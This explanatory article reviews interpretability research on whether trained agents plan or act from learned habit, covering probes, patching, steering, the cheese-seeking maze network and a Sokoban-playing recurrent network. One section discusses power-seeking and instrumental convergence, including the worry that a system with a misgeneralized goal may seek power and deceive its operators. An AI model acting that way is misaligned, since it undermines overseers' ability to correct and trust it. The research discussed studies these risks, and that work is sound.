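# Planning or Learned Habit: Interpretability Evidence on What Drives Goal-Directed Behavior in Neural Networks

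## Planning, habit and the tools for looking inside a network

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the network does some task well. Engineers choose the task and the procedure, but they do not write the rules the finished network follows and often do not know what those rules are. This lack of knowledge matters most for networks that act, such as those that play games, find their way through mazes or carry out instructions on a computer. Such a network may work out where its actions will lead, or it may repeat responses that were rewarded in training, and the two can look the same from outside. Interpretability researchers can sometimes tell them apart by studying the computations inside the network.

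For example, two agents might move around a grid where every level has an exit behind a locked door and a key off to one side. The first agent's goal is to reach the exit. It fetches the key because it predicts that the key will open the door and let it through. The key is an instrumental subgoal, which the agent pursues only because it helps achieve a further goal. The second agent makes no predictions, but it was rewarded in training for picking up keys and for walking through open doors, and it now does each whenever it sees the chance. On the training levels, both agents fetch the key and reach the exit.

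Without the door, the first agent walks straight to the exit, while the second still detours for the key. If the door stays but a lever replaces the key, the first agent pulls the lever, provided it can predict what the lever does, while the second has no learned response to it.

An agent can pass the first of these tests without predicting anything if it has learned a slightly more complex rule, such as "locked door in view, so fetch the key." Like an agent that plans, it will ignore the key once the door is gone. Only the lever test distinguishes the two.

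Real experiments come close to this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a grid where a key unlocks the way to the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward, to train an agent in mazes with keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although collecting the surplus keys only delayed its reward.

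The trail of collected keys fits the second agent, but it would also fit a network that has come to treat keys as an end in themselves and plans its route to them well. That network would have the wrong goal, but it wouldn't lack foresight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a simple example to show that an agent can produce very bad outcomes in certain environments if it mistakes a person's instrumental goals for terminal ones, which are ends in themselves.

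### Planning, heuristic, habit

Planning here means decision-time planning, in which an agent forms possible sequences of future actions, predicts their consequences and compares them to choose an action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into three conditions. The agent must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

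Each condition rules out some cases. A memorized route that the agent replays may guide its steps, but the agent never evaluated it. A network might also forecast its own next ten moves as a by-product but never use the forecast, and so fail the third condition.

Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning required an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will change. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, searches through such a model. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement because they study a model-free agent, which is neither given a model of its environment nor built with a component to learn one. Such an agent can still meet their definition if it has learned to predict consequences in some other way. This looser definition is close to usage elsewhere. Classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that reach a goal, and neuroscientists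 describe it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

The rival explanation is a heuristic, a learned rule that links features of the present situation to an action or a judgment without predicting consequences. In chess, for example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once, a "fork", often wins material. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a network could learn to play forks purely from how they look on the board. It would play many good moves that way. A habit is a heuristic that keeps producing a behavior after that behavior has stopped serving its goal, such as the detour to a key that opens nothing.

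Psychologists have studied this distinction for decades, mostly by training rats to press levers for food. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria for goal-directed action: it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. These criteria lead to two tests. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the reward unattractive, for instance by making the food taste bad, and sees whether the animal keeps pressing. In contingency degradation, the experimenter breaks the link between pressing the lever and getting the reward. Taking away the door is closest to contingency degradation, because the exit is as valuable as before but the key no longer helps to reach it.

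Research on humans suggests that it is risky to judge from behavior alone whether an action is planned or habitual. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) paid people for pressing a key and trained one response four times as much as another. They then changed the odds so that pressing earned a reward 60 percent of the time and not pressing earned one 90 percent of the time. If practice makes habits, people should have persisted longer with the heavily trained response. In the first of three experiments, the response rate fell from about 0.9 per second to a little under 0.4 for both responses, and the extra training had no detectable effect in any of the experiments.

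Persistence can also be mistaken for habit. In several earlier studies, participants kept pressing for a food after eating their fill of it, and some researchers took this as habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps for later. They replaced the food with money and made the devalued outcome a loss. Habit-like responding dropped sharply, and what remained was more common among people who had misunderstood the instructions. Similarly, it would be a mistake to call the grid agent's detour a habit if the agent had only failed to register that the door was gone.

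Systems can also mix planning and habit, and probably often do. Dolan and Dayan describe goal-directed and habitual control as two ends of what is likely a spectrum. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) proposes that a goal-directed process chooses among whole sequences of actions, and the chosen sequence then runs by habit. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker who decides to make tea, then puts in the bag, pours the water and fills the cup on autopilot. A network could likewise plan which room to reach and cross each room by habit. It could also plan but judge the end of each plan by a heuristic, as chess programs do when they search a few moves ahead and then score the position with a learned rule of thumb. The question of whether a system plans is therefore often too coarse, and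 it is better to ask it about one kind of choice at a time.

### Why the difference matters for power

Seeking the key is a small example of power-seeking, which worries AI safety researchers on a larger scale. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or options, including the option of continuing to run. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of very different designs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took steps against it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with a wide range of final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this in 2021. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal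 to keep options open, and staying switched on is one way to do that.

Drawing on this literature, Langosco and colleagues worry that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may seek power and deceive its operators because doing so helps it achieve that goal.

The theorem is about optimal behavior, however, and doesn't explain how a trained network arrives at its behavior. The informal argument does assume a mechanism, in which the system can recognize that power would help. Such a system should seek power in situations unlike any in training, by means it has never used, much as the first agent pulls the lever. It should also hold back where power is useless or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. A system that learned to grab resources out of habit, because grabbing them was rewarded in training, should do it where the learned cues recur, whether or not it helps, and should miss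 opportunities that look unfamiliar.

The two predictions differ clearly only if the cues are narrow. A language model learns from human writing in which people protect themselves and bargain for advantage in a wide range of settings, so a learned rule might have cues broad enough to fire almost anywhere. Behavior in a situation the experimenter considers new would then be weaker evidence, because the training data may include similar situations. This is one reason to examine the inside of the network. The other is that reasoned and habitual power-seeking are only two of the competing explanations for the same act.

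### Four tools

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and the numbers it computes at each layer are called its activations. Interpretability researchers read or change these activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the methods for doing so, and research on planning mostly uses four of them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. To test whether the grid agent's activations show that a door is present, they would record the activations on a few thousand levels, label each record "door" or "no door", train a probe on some of the levels, and check whether it predicts the labels on the rest. Because a powerful enough probe can learn to work out the answer by itself, careful researchers keep probes simple and compare them with a baseline, such as a probe trained on only the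 raw input or on random labels.

Activation patching takes some activations from one run of the network and puts them into another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, do this with a network that counts shapes in a picture. They show it a picture with two shapes and a picture with one of them removed, then copy the activations for the missing shape from the first run into the second; if they do this in an early layer, the answer changes from one to two. In general researchers choose a score M, such as how strongly the network prefers the right answer, and calculate

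effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run).

A large effect means the output depended on whatever differed between the two sets of activations, so what a patch can show depends on the choice of the second input.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, to see what the network can no longer do. Small language models contain induction heads, which are components that continue repeated patterns. After A B C A B, for example, they raise the chance of C. Ablating these heads in a small model makes it worse at using earlier text to predict what comes next. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because a network often holds the same information in several places and can still work without one of them.

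Steering adds to or edits activations in order to push behavior in a predicted direction. One common recipe averages a language model's activations over requests that it refuses, subtracts the average over requests that it grants, and adds a multiple of the difference, v, to the activations h while the model handles a new request:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the push, which makes the model more likely to refuse. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found in one setting may fail in another, and that a push can work through side effects largely unrelated to the mechanism the researcher had in mind.

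### Decodable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The information may have no effect on later layers, or the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with it.

Huang and Chang's counting network shows that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to which activations affect the answer. In the last layers, probes on the image patches that contain shapes recover the total count with more than 90 percent accuracy, yet patching those activations no longer changes the answer. In the middle layers, probes recover the count poorly, but patching a single shape's activations can flip the answer from one to two. The network is small and the task is artificial, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

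Larger models show a milder version of this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. The researchers split the activations into thousands of separate features and ranked them twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent, so anyone using the probe's weights to find the mechanism would have looked mostly at the wrong features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list still flipped 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for random features. On held-out statements, the gap between the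 shared and probe-only features was narrower, at 12 percent against 8.5.

The result closest to planning comes from *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. Simple probes could read many facts about the puzzle from those states, but deleting the directions the probes found did about as little damage as deleting random ones.

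For this reason, causal tests, in which researchers change a network's activations and watch the output, are stronger evidence of planning than probes. Probes are still useful because a causal test can show that some activations matter without showing what they represent, which a probe can suggest. The most convincing studies use both methods. Bush and colleagues, for example, read planned moves from a network, then rewrite them and check whether its play changes to match.

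Even a causal test has to target the right representation. Suppose researchers erase the grid agent's representation of the locked door, and the agent stops fetching the key. An agent that plans would react this way, but so would one that follows the rule "locked door in view, so fetch the key". To distinguish them, researchers would have to leave the representation of the door intact and find the prediction that the key will open it. If they could change that prediction to "the key will not fit", an agent that plans should leave the key where it is. The agent that follows the rule would have no such prediction to change.

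## Goal signals in a maze-solving network

In 2023, researchers found a representation of a goal inside a trained network and showed that they could move it. The network, which steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, comes from the same project as the agent that gathered surplus keys. Langosco and colleagues built it to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for the task to Hubinger, who proposed in 2019 that an agent might learn the usual location of its goal instead of the goal itself.

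Langosco and colleagues generated mazes at random but always put the cheese in the top-right corner. When they later put it elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained networks on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere in a top-right region, and they varied the region's size. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese elsewhere in the maze, but location kept some influence until the region was quite large.

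More varied training also helped in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on the normal game learned to run to the end and mostly ignored a coin placed anywhere else. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made this failure much rarer. Shah and colleagues reproduced the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and showed that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

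All of this evidence is behavioral. Langosco and colleagues formally define a policy as misgeneralizing if it earns little reward in the new environment while its path looks more like an agent pursuing some goal than like an arbitrary fixed rule. A planner and a set of heuristics could both meet that definition. The researchers say explicitly that their work does not address whether the networks had learned an optimization process.

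### The choice at the fork

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network trained with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which detect small patterns at every position in an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory between steps, so any planning would have to happen afresh within a single pass through the layers.

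With the cheese outside its training region, this mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and occasionally it stops somewhere else altogether. To find out what decides this, Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the 5×5 region and the mouse had to choose. These mazes contain a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner part ways. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so anyone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, reached 82.4 percent using three:

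- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner,
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese,
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each of these grew. The second effect is expected of an agent that plans and prefers earlier rewards to later ones. The third is odd because these mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct path between any two squares, and an efficient planner would consider only the length of that path. Cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it.

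The evidence that straight-line distance has an effect is weaker than the headline result suggests. Straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square tend to rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate, and dropping straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent. Mini and colleagues fitted the same regression to 13 networks with different training regions. The weight on straight-line distance was zero for three of them and slightly positive for a fourth. The researchers say they are more cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps.

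Distance from the cheese to the corner is the strongest predictor, and without it accuracy falls to 75.9 percent. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a blog post that preceded the paper, describes two mazes that illustrate this. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese on its way to the corner. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it doesn't make a two-square detour. A planner that assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner should have been more willing to make the shorter detour. During training, the mouse had only found cheese near the corner.

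### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that responds to one kind of feature across the whole maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 with high values around the cheese, wherever they put it. The pattern was clearest in channel 55.

They then used activation patching to check whether the network uses this signal. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze and looked at the most likely move at the decision square. That move changed in 40 percent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly through the cheese's position. They seem to carry something else too, because otherwise patching from a maze with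 cheese in the same place should have changed nothing, however different its walls were.

The contrast is weaker when the change in action probabilities is averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The probabilities changed by 1.26 percent when the donor's cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Mini and colleagues had expected a larger difference. Averaging over all squares may understate the effect, since the mouse would make the same move along most of a corridor wherever the cheese was. Still, the "same place" figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location.

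The best-known result of the study is an edit to a single number. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at a chosen spot, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the normalized path probability

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the correct move at each of the t steps on the direct path from the start to the target. On 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

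P is a kind of average per step, not a success rate, so it can be well above zero even when the mouse will probably take a wrong turn. If the mouse has a 99 percent chance of the correct move at nine steps of a ten-step path but only a 1 percent chance at the one fork that matters, P is still about 0.63. A commenter on the team's post asked how often the edit would bring the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes. One of the researchers guessed, without calculating the rates, about 50 percent for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right.

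The edit works best for squares near the path from the start to the top-right corner. Real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must contain cheese-related circuits outside the 11 channels.

### Adding and subtracting a goal

The team's other method was steering. They recorded the activations A at the same layer with the mouse on its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and took the difference:

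v_cheese = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese).

As the mouse moved, they added α times this fixed vector to the activations at every step. When they subtracted the vector (α = −1), the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. On the starting square this is true by construction, because the subtraction leaves exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. But the same vector kept working as the mouse moved and the rest of the activations changed. Random numbers of similar size didn't have this effect and made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent. Adding the cheese vector (α = +1), however, hardly changed the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square in 100 mazes.

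In a separate post, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, describes a second vector. He edited a maze to open a path to the extreme top-right square, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the edited maze's. Turner reports that adding this "top-right vector" draws the mouse more strongly to the corner, while subtracting it has almost no effect. This is the reverse of the first vector's pattern, and he says he doesn't know why it happens.

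| Vector | What differs between the two mazes | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | The first contains cheese | Almost none | The mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | The first has a path to the extreme corner | The mouse heads for the corner | Almost none |

The team suggests that the network already detects the cheese well, so adding the cheese vector does nothing, while subtracting it erases the signal. The same reasoning might explain the top-right vector. The original maze has no path to the extreme corner, so there is no signal to subtract, but adding the vector supplies one. This is conjecture, and the pattern has at least one exception. In the network trained with a 6×6 cheese region, Turner found a maze where adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking.

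The vectors' effects also combine. When the team subtracted the first vector and added the second, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, as if each edit affected a separate part of the decision.

### Seeing the cheese or wanting it

Turner calls these "motivational vectors", but the suggested explanation for the asymmetry concerns perception. Subtracting the cheese vector may make the mouse ignore the cheese by preventing the rest of the network from detecting that cheese is present.

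Two findings support this reading. The cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first, so the vector seems to represent the cheese's presence at a location rather than its desirability. In several mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector produced the same behavior as removing the cheese. Mini and colleagues describe the idea that subtraction "hides the cheese" from the network as an important approximation, but not a full explanation.

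Subtracting the cheese vector is more like hiding a rat's food than making it unattractive, as outcome devaluation does. This matters for judging whether the mouse acts on a goal, because either change would stop the behavior, but only devaluation tests whether the behavior depends on wanting the outcome. A similar change of goal can test the motive behind power-seeking.

A commenter on the team's post objected in much the same way that channel 55 might simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, rather than being part of a motivation to seek it. One of the researchers answered that any motivation must be made of parts that don't look motivational on their own. He uses "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place, provided that the place changes when the cheese moves. Another reason the team gave is that channels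 42, 55 and 88 all encode the cheese's position but seem to encourage its pursuit under slightly different conditions, which wouldn't be necessary if they only recorded location.

The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing its beliefs may alter its behavior in ways that are hard to predict.

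Another commenter proposed a way to find where the network shifts from decoding the image to choosing its moves. Subtracting the cheese from the image's pixels would trivially remove it, and subtraction should keep working at later layers as long as they are still mostly decoding the image. The shift would be at the layer where subtraction stops working. According to Turner's post, the team subtracted the vector at every available layer, but only to pick the one that looked most interesting.

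### Several goals or one

The team interprets the mouse through shard theory, an account of learned values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. A shard is a "contextually activated decision influence", a learned tendency that certain situations switch on. On this reading, the mouse has competing shards instead of a single goal. One shard influences it to move toward cheese, most strongly when the cheese is near the mouse or the corner. Another influences it to move toward the corner, and the mouse follows whichever influence is stronger.

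The training set-up gives this some support. A mouse trained with cheese in the exact corner could earn every reward by going to the corner. With cheese placed in a 5×5 region, a mouse that only went to the corner would often miss it, and a mouse that only pursued cheese would find it in any maze. The trained mouse fits neither description. In the post's comments, Turner argues that this counts against the idea that training selects goals strictly by how much reward they earn, with other learning tendencies only breaking ties. A critic replies that hardly anyone holds that idea, because it would imply that networks simply memorize their training data.

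Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether the mouse treats the corner as a step on the way to the cheese. In a maze where it was equally far from both, the mouse had moved away from the cheese and toward the corner. If the corner were an instrumental subgoal, the mouse should turn back for the cheese once it got there. They placed the mouse in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left, using only one maze. The moves toward the cheese had a combined probability of less than 10 percent, which is consistent with an attraction to the corner for its own sake.

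Later work on the same network found something like competing influences on the mouse's moves near the output. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a student project, examined channel 121 in the last convolutional layer. When the cheese is in its training region, high activity in this channel almost always means that the path to the cheese leads up. When the cheese is elsewhere, high activity still sends the mouse up in 95 percent of the mazes tested, usually the wrong way. Editing the channel in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40 to 52 percent. The study proposes that many such components each favor a particular move and that the last layers add up their effects. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) likewise found that the nearness of the cheese has the most influence in the later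 layers.

However, the behavior alone can't show that there are several goals. A single utility function could produce the same choices if it gave cheese more value near the corner, and the regression would fit just as well. The researchers found better evidence for separate goals when they weakened the pull of the cheese without damaging the mouse's ability to reach the corner. Even that evidence is one-sided, because they found channels for the cheese but none for the corner.

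*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues that shard theory consists of several related claims that need to be assessed separately. The maze network supports the claim that an agent can have several goals that depend on context. It does little to answer the objection that shard theory fails to explain how a coherent, capable agent could develop from competing shards. Interpreting the network in terms of shards also doesn't settle whether the mouse plans, since a shard could be a simple heuristic or could favor some plans over others.

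A larger study of behavior has since tested how goals combine. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in small mazes. Some learned one goal, others learned a second afterwards. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations and gave every object a score s, so that

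P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of pairs held out from the fit. Nothing in training had required such consistency, because the agents in this part of the study had never had to choose between two objects.

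These results partly support both shard theorists and their critics. One list of scores captures most of an agent's choices, as we would expect if the agent had a single utility function. But agents that had learned a second goal still valued features of the first, which is easier to explain if training adds new attractions without removing old ones. The students had made a similar guess about the mouse. They thought it first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about cheese, and finished training before the first habit had disappeared.

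Predicting which features an agent will come to value is harder. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than on color. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line instead favored color, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

### From a goal signal to a plan

The maze experiments show that the network represents a target location and that this representation helps determine where the mouse goes. But none of the edits shows that the network represents future moves or predicted outcomes, and planning requires both. Moving the target would change the behavior of both a network that compares routes and one that follows a rule such as "take the branch that leads to the marked square".

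Applying that rule in a maze takes some computation but doesn't require comparing routes. One standard method is to fill in every dead end that doesn't contain the target, then fill in the new dead ends this creates, and so on until only the path to the target remains. Each round needs only information about neighboring squares, which suits a convolutional network. Mini and colleagues' experiments don't test whether their network does anything like this. Their mazes also have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two places, and the experiments can't show whether the network would choose the better of two.

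Networks trained this way choose moves and also estimate how much reward will follow from the present state. A CoinRun experiment gives a reason not to assume that these estimates drive the moves. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The reward estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually lies, but the agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The network was therefore not simply choosing moves that led to the states it rated highest.

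Research on maze-solving transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, has found another ingredient of planning, an internal representation of the maze. These models receive a maze as a text list of connected squares and learn to write out the path. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues could reconstruct the whole maze from the activations at a single token, a unit of text the model processes. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites similar findings by Nolte and colleagues, who also identified "adjacency heads", components that follow the maze's connections.

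Early attempts to change such a model's behavior by editing what the probes had found did not work. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, succeeded with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In two models that solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of their mazes, they found features that each represented one connection between squares. When they switched on the feature for a connection that didn't exist, a model would often draw its path through the wall. This happened in 35 percent of cases in the first model.

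Switching a connection off worked less well than switching one on, the reverse of the result for the cheese vector. The first model could not handle mazes with more connections than its training mazes had, so it already failed on the examples from which the researchers wanted to remove a connection. Spies and colleagues suggest that the second model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. How easily a signal can be erased may therefore depend on the network.

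A map of connections is closer to a prediction of consequences than a goal signal is, because it specifies where each move can lead. But these mazes also had only one solution each, and the models had learned from examples of correct paths. The edits show that the map shapes the path a model writes, but not that the model considers any other path first. Researchers have found stronger evidence of planning in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, where they can read the agent's route from the activations before the agent takes it.

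## Finding stored plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a box at the entrance to a corridor can block the way to everything behind it.

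Researchers use Sokoban to study planning because these pushes are irreversible. A player that always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target can make the level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes apparent. The usual rewards encourage this greedy strategy, because the network gains 1 point for putting a box on a target and loses 1 for pushing it off again. It also gains 10 points for finishing the level and loses a small amount at every step. A program generates the levels, most with four boxes and an 8×8 playing area, and it makes too many for the network to memorize the solutions.

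### A player that improves with waiting

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network that became the standard subject of this research, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each layer keeps a memory laid out as a grid and updates every position using the current image of the board and the contents of neighboring positions. Most later studies use DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run through the layers is called a "tick". The memory carries over between moves, so a computation can continue while the agent plays. The network is model-free and has no built-in search procedure.

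Guez and colleagues tested for planning by looking only at behavior. They reasoned that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of unseen levels, while three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56 and 84 percent. DRC(3,3) had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven.

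To test whether extra time helped, the researchers held the agent still at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same image. With up to ten of these "thinking steps", it solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and measured a gain of 4.7 percentage points from six thinking steps. Their copy solved 6.9 percent of the levels only with the extra time, but it solved another 2.2 percent only without it.

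Extra time would help a network that searches through possible moves, but it would also help one that applies learned rules and needs several rounds to pass information across the board and settle on an answer. Guez and colleagues chose not to define planning by what happens inside the agent, so their results leave both explanations open.

### Reading a plan off the board

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3), which solved 97.3 percent of unseen levels, and looked for plans in its memory. They guessed that a network with a grid-shaped memory would store its plan square by square, and they defined two concepts that it might use:

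- **Agent Approach Direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
- **Box Push Direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go.

Each concept gives every square one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the agent finished the level.

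A "1×1 probe" predicts a square's label from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, using only 160 adjustable weights. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation of each square, which shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target, the agent or nothing.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be accurate and useless. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which for each label combines precision P (how many of the probe's predictions of that label are right) with recall R (how many of the squares with that label it finds):

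F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Averaging the five scores gives every label equal weight. The table shows these averages, with the range across the network's three layers.

| Concept | What the probe sees | F1 from the network's memory | F1 from the raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction | One square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction | 3×3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction | One square | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
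| Box Push Direction | 3×3 squares | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

Adding the neighboring squares helps the baseline probe far more than it helps the probes on the network's memory, so the network seems to store information about a square at the matching place in its memory. The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it covers at most nine squares, while the network's layers have gathered information from across the board by the time they write to a square's place in memory. The gap between the memory probes and the baseline shows that the network has computed something about its own future behavior, but it doesn't show how the network did so.

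The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when plotted as arrows on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted these probes for their own network and could predict at least 90 percent of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

The arrows, though, form a map of routes rather than a list of moves. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, the probes did only slightly better than their baseline, even with a whole layer's memory as input. The box arrows also don't show the order in which the boxes will move. Taufeeque and colleagues recovered some of that information with a separate probe that predicted the next box to move with an F1 of 0.74. The evidence that the network forms plans is therefore strong if a set of connected routes counts as a plan, but weaker if a plan must be a complete sequence of actions.

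### How routes grow and change

Bush and colleagues watched plans develop by reading the map after each tick. Lines of arrows grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, and several lines can grow during the same tick. The researchers liken this to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at once. The method suits Sokoban well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to begin.

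The network replaces some of its early routes. In one level, the first arrows lead a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route that leaves the corridor open. In another level, the arrows at first send two boxes to the same target, although one of the boxes can't reach any other target. The network then redirects the other box, which can reach a different target.

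The researchers also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows rerouted around it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to the shortcut in three of five examples. The network even formed routes on boards with the agent removed, where it could not move anything, though on some of these boards the routes later faded.

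These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see, usually with five examples of each pattern. They show that the network can revise a route, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

In a larger measurement, the agent was given five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of each of 1,000 levels. Over those ticks, the arrows got steadily better at predicting the agent's later moves. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the plan improves. But the score measures only how well the arrows match the agent's later moves, so it would rise in the same way if the network were gradually settling on a bad route.

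### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues used steering to edit the map and test whether the agent acts on it. They took the weights that a probe uses to recognize a label and added them to the memory at a square, which makes the probe detect that label more strongly there.

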